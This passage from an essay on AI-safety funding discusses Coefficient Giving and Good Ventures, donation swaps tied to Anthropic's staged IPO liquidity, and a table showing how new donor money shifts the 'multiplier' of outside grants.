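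A member of Coefficient Giving's staff replied that it was already happy to fund many of SFF's grantees, and that it sometimes had private information that made a grant look worse. He also pointed out that extra money can do some good and still fall short of the funding bar. But the recommender had a point about existing groups. Coefficient Giving can raise a trusted grantee's budget with much less work than it takes to create a new organisation, as its $68 million renewal for Epoch AI suggests. The shortage of people limits new projects more than it limits how much funders can give.

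A donor's money is therefore worth more when it comes with somebody who can choose grants well. A donor who brings $5 million and relies on Coefficient Giving's staff uses up some of their scarce time. If the donor instead spends six months persuading a good engineer to start a security organisation, and funds it with the same amount, that adds a project that didn't exist. This is true even if Good Ventures would have funded the project, because nobody there had found the founder.

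### Money that comes late or with conditions

Other people in the field think money is still scarce where and when it matters most, and that a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 can't. A new policy group needs years to earn legislators' trust, and a student choosing between a safety job and an ordinary AI job won't wait while a foundation hires staff.

This argument dates from before Anthropic announced its IPO, which came sooner than some of its supporters expected. But the IPO releases the money in stages. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must schedule their sales in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days after making a plan before they can sell. ABC News reports that many employees can't sell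 or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

Donors can sometimes bring this money forward by swapping donations. Suppose Ana normally gives $50,000 a year to malaria charities. Ben works at Anthropic and wants to support AI safety, but he can't sell his shares yet. Ana gives her $50,000 to an AI safety group now, and Ben promises to give the same amount to her malaria charities next year. Both causes get their money, and the AI safety group gets it months earlier than Ben could have given it. Ana takes the risk that Ben won't keep his promise if Anthropic's shares collapse.

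Some limits will remain after the shares become easy to sell. METR won't accept money from Anthropic's staff, and the Public Benefit Fund can't use its shares for lobbying or political gifts. The OpenAI Foundation might hesitate to fund work that would hurt OpenAI's business. Many employees will be busy and may leave their decisions to the same few advisers everyone else uses.

Expected money can affect grants before it arrives. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, a longer version of the same Associated Press story, quotes Berger as saying in July that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to these trends. If Good Ventures spends more now because it expects other donors to pay for more later, it will fund some projects in 2026 that it would otherwise have declined, so its marginal dollar will do less good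 that year, even though most of the new donors haven't sold any shares.

### What more money does to the multiplier

More money lowers the value of a marginal dollar, but it lowers the multiplier only if it goes to the gaps Good Ventures leaves. Manifund's total for listed funders rises from $566 million in 2025 to an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. (Its summer edition had $554 million and $1.78 billion.) If the supply of good projects stayed the same and *η* (the rate of diminishing returns from the formula for excluded work) were 0.5, the marginal dollar would do 45% less good in 2026 than in 2025. The fall would be 30% if *η* were 0.3 and 61% if it were 0.8.

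Suppose that a fifth of the 2025 money went to gaps that Good Ventures left and the rest went to work it was willing to support, and that an extra dollar would do equal good in either area if both had the same funding. With an *η* of 0.5, a dollar in the gaps would have done twice as much good in 2025 as Good Ventures' marginal dollar. The table shows how this multiplier changes depending on where the extra $1.28 billion goes.

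| Share of the new money that goes to the gaps | Value of Good Ventures' marginal dollar | Value of a dollar in the gaps | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new money | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| None | 0.51 | 2 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 0.55 | 1.11 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| 63% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |

If none of the new money goes to the gaps, the multiplier almost doubles, but only because Good Ventures' marginal grant does less good. An outside donor's dollar does exactly as much good as before. If 20% goes to the gaps, the multiplier stays at 2, but the outside donor's dollar does little more than half as much good as before. Putting 63% into the gaps is the most useful way to divide the money, and at that point an outside donor's dollar does no more good than Good Ventures' marginal dollar.

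Good Ventures' own growth could have the same effect on Coefficient Giving's estimate. With an *η* of 0.5 and no new projects, the rise from $351 million in 2025 to an expected $1 billion in 2026 would turn a multiplier of 2 to 5 into one of about 3.4 to 8.4, without making any outside grant better. But the supply of good projects has probably grown too. Coefficient Giving said in 2025 that better AI models had given safety researchers useful new tools, and that many more qualified people wanted to work in the field.

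Funders other than Coefficient Giving account for 54% of the increase on Manifund's list, but much of their money will go to work that Good Ventures also supports. The gaps in Good Ventures' funding will fill at different speeds. Anthropic's employees can give to the rationalist groups and digital minds research that Good Ventures withdrew from in 2024, so the multipliers in those areas could fall quickly once the employees can sell their shares. Their gifts also count as outside money for most groups with a 50% limit, which leaves fewer implicit matches for other donors.

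A conservative think tank or a European policy group won't benefit as much as other groups from an influx of donors who work for AI companies in San Francisco. Evaluators that refuse those donors' money won't benefit directly. The multiplier for all these groups could rise even as the field gets richer, unless donors without ties to AI companies shift their own money towards them.

Berger also said in July, "I do not expect us to play an overwhelmingly dominant role". If he is right, Good Ventures' marginal dollar will become a less natural standard of comparison. Suppose a gift does 2 units of good per dollar, Good Ventures' marginal dollar does 1, and the marginal dollar of a new AI fund in a hurry to spend does 0.5. The gift's multiplier is 2 against Good Ventures and 4 against the new fund, so an adviser who quotes a multiplier will have to say which funder it refers to.
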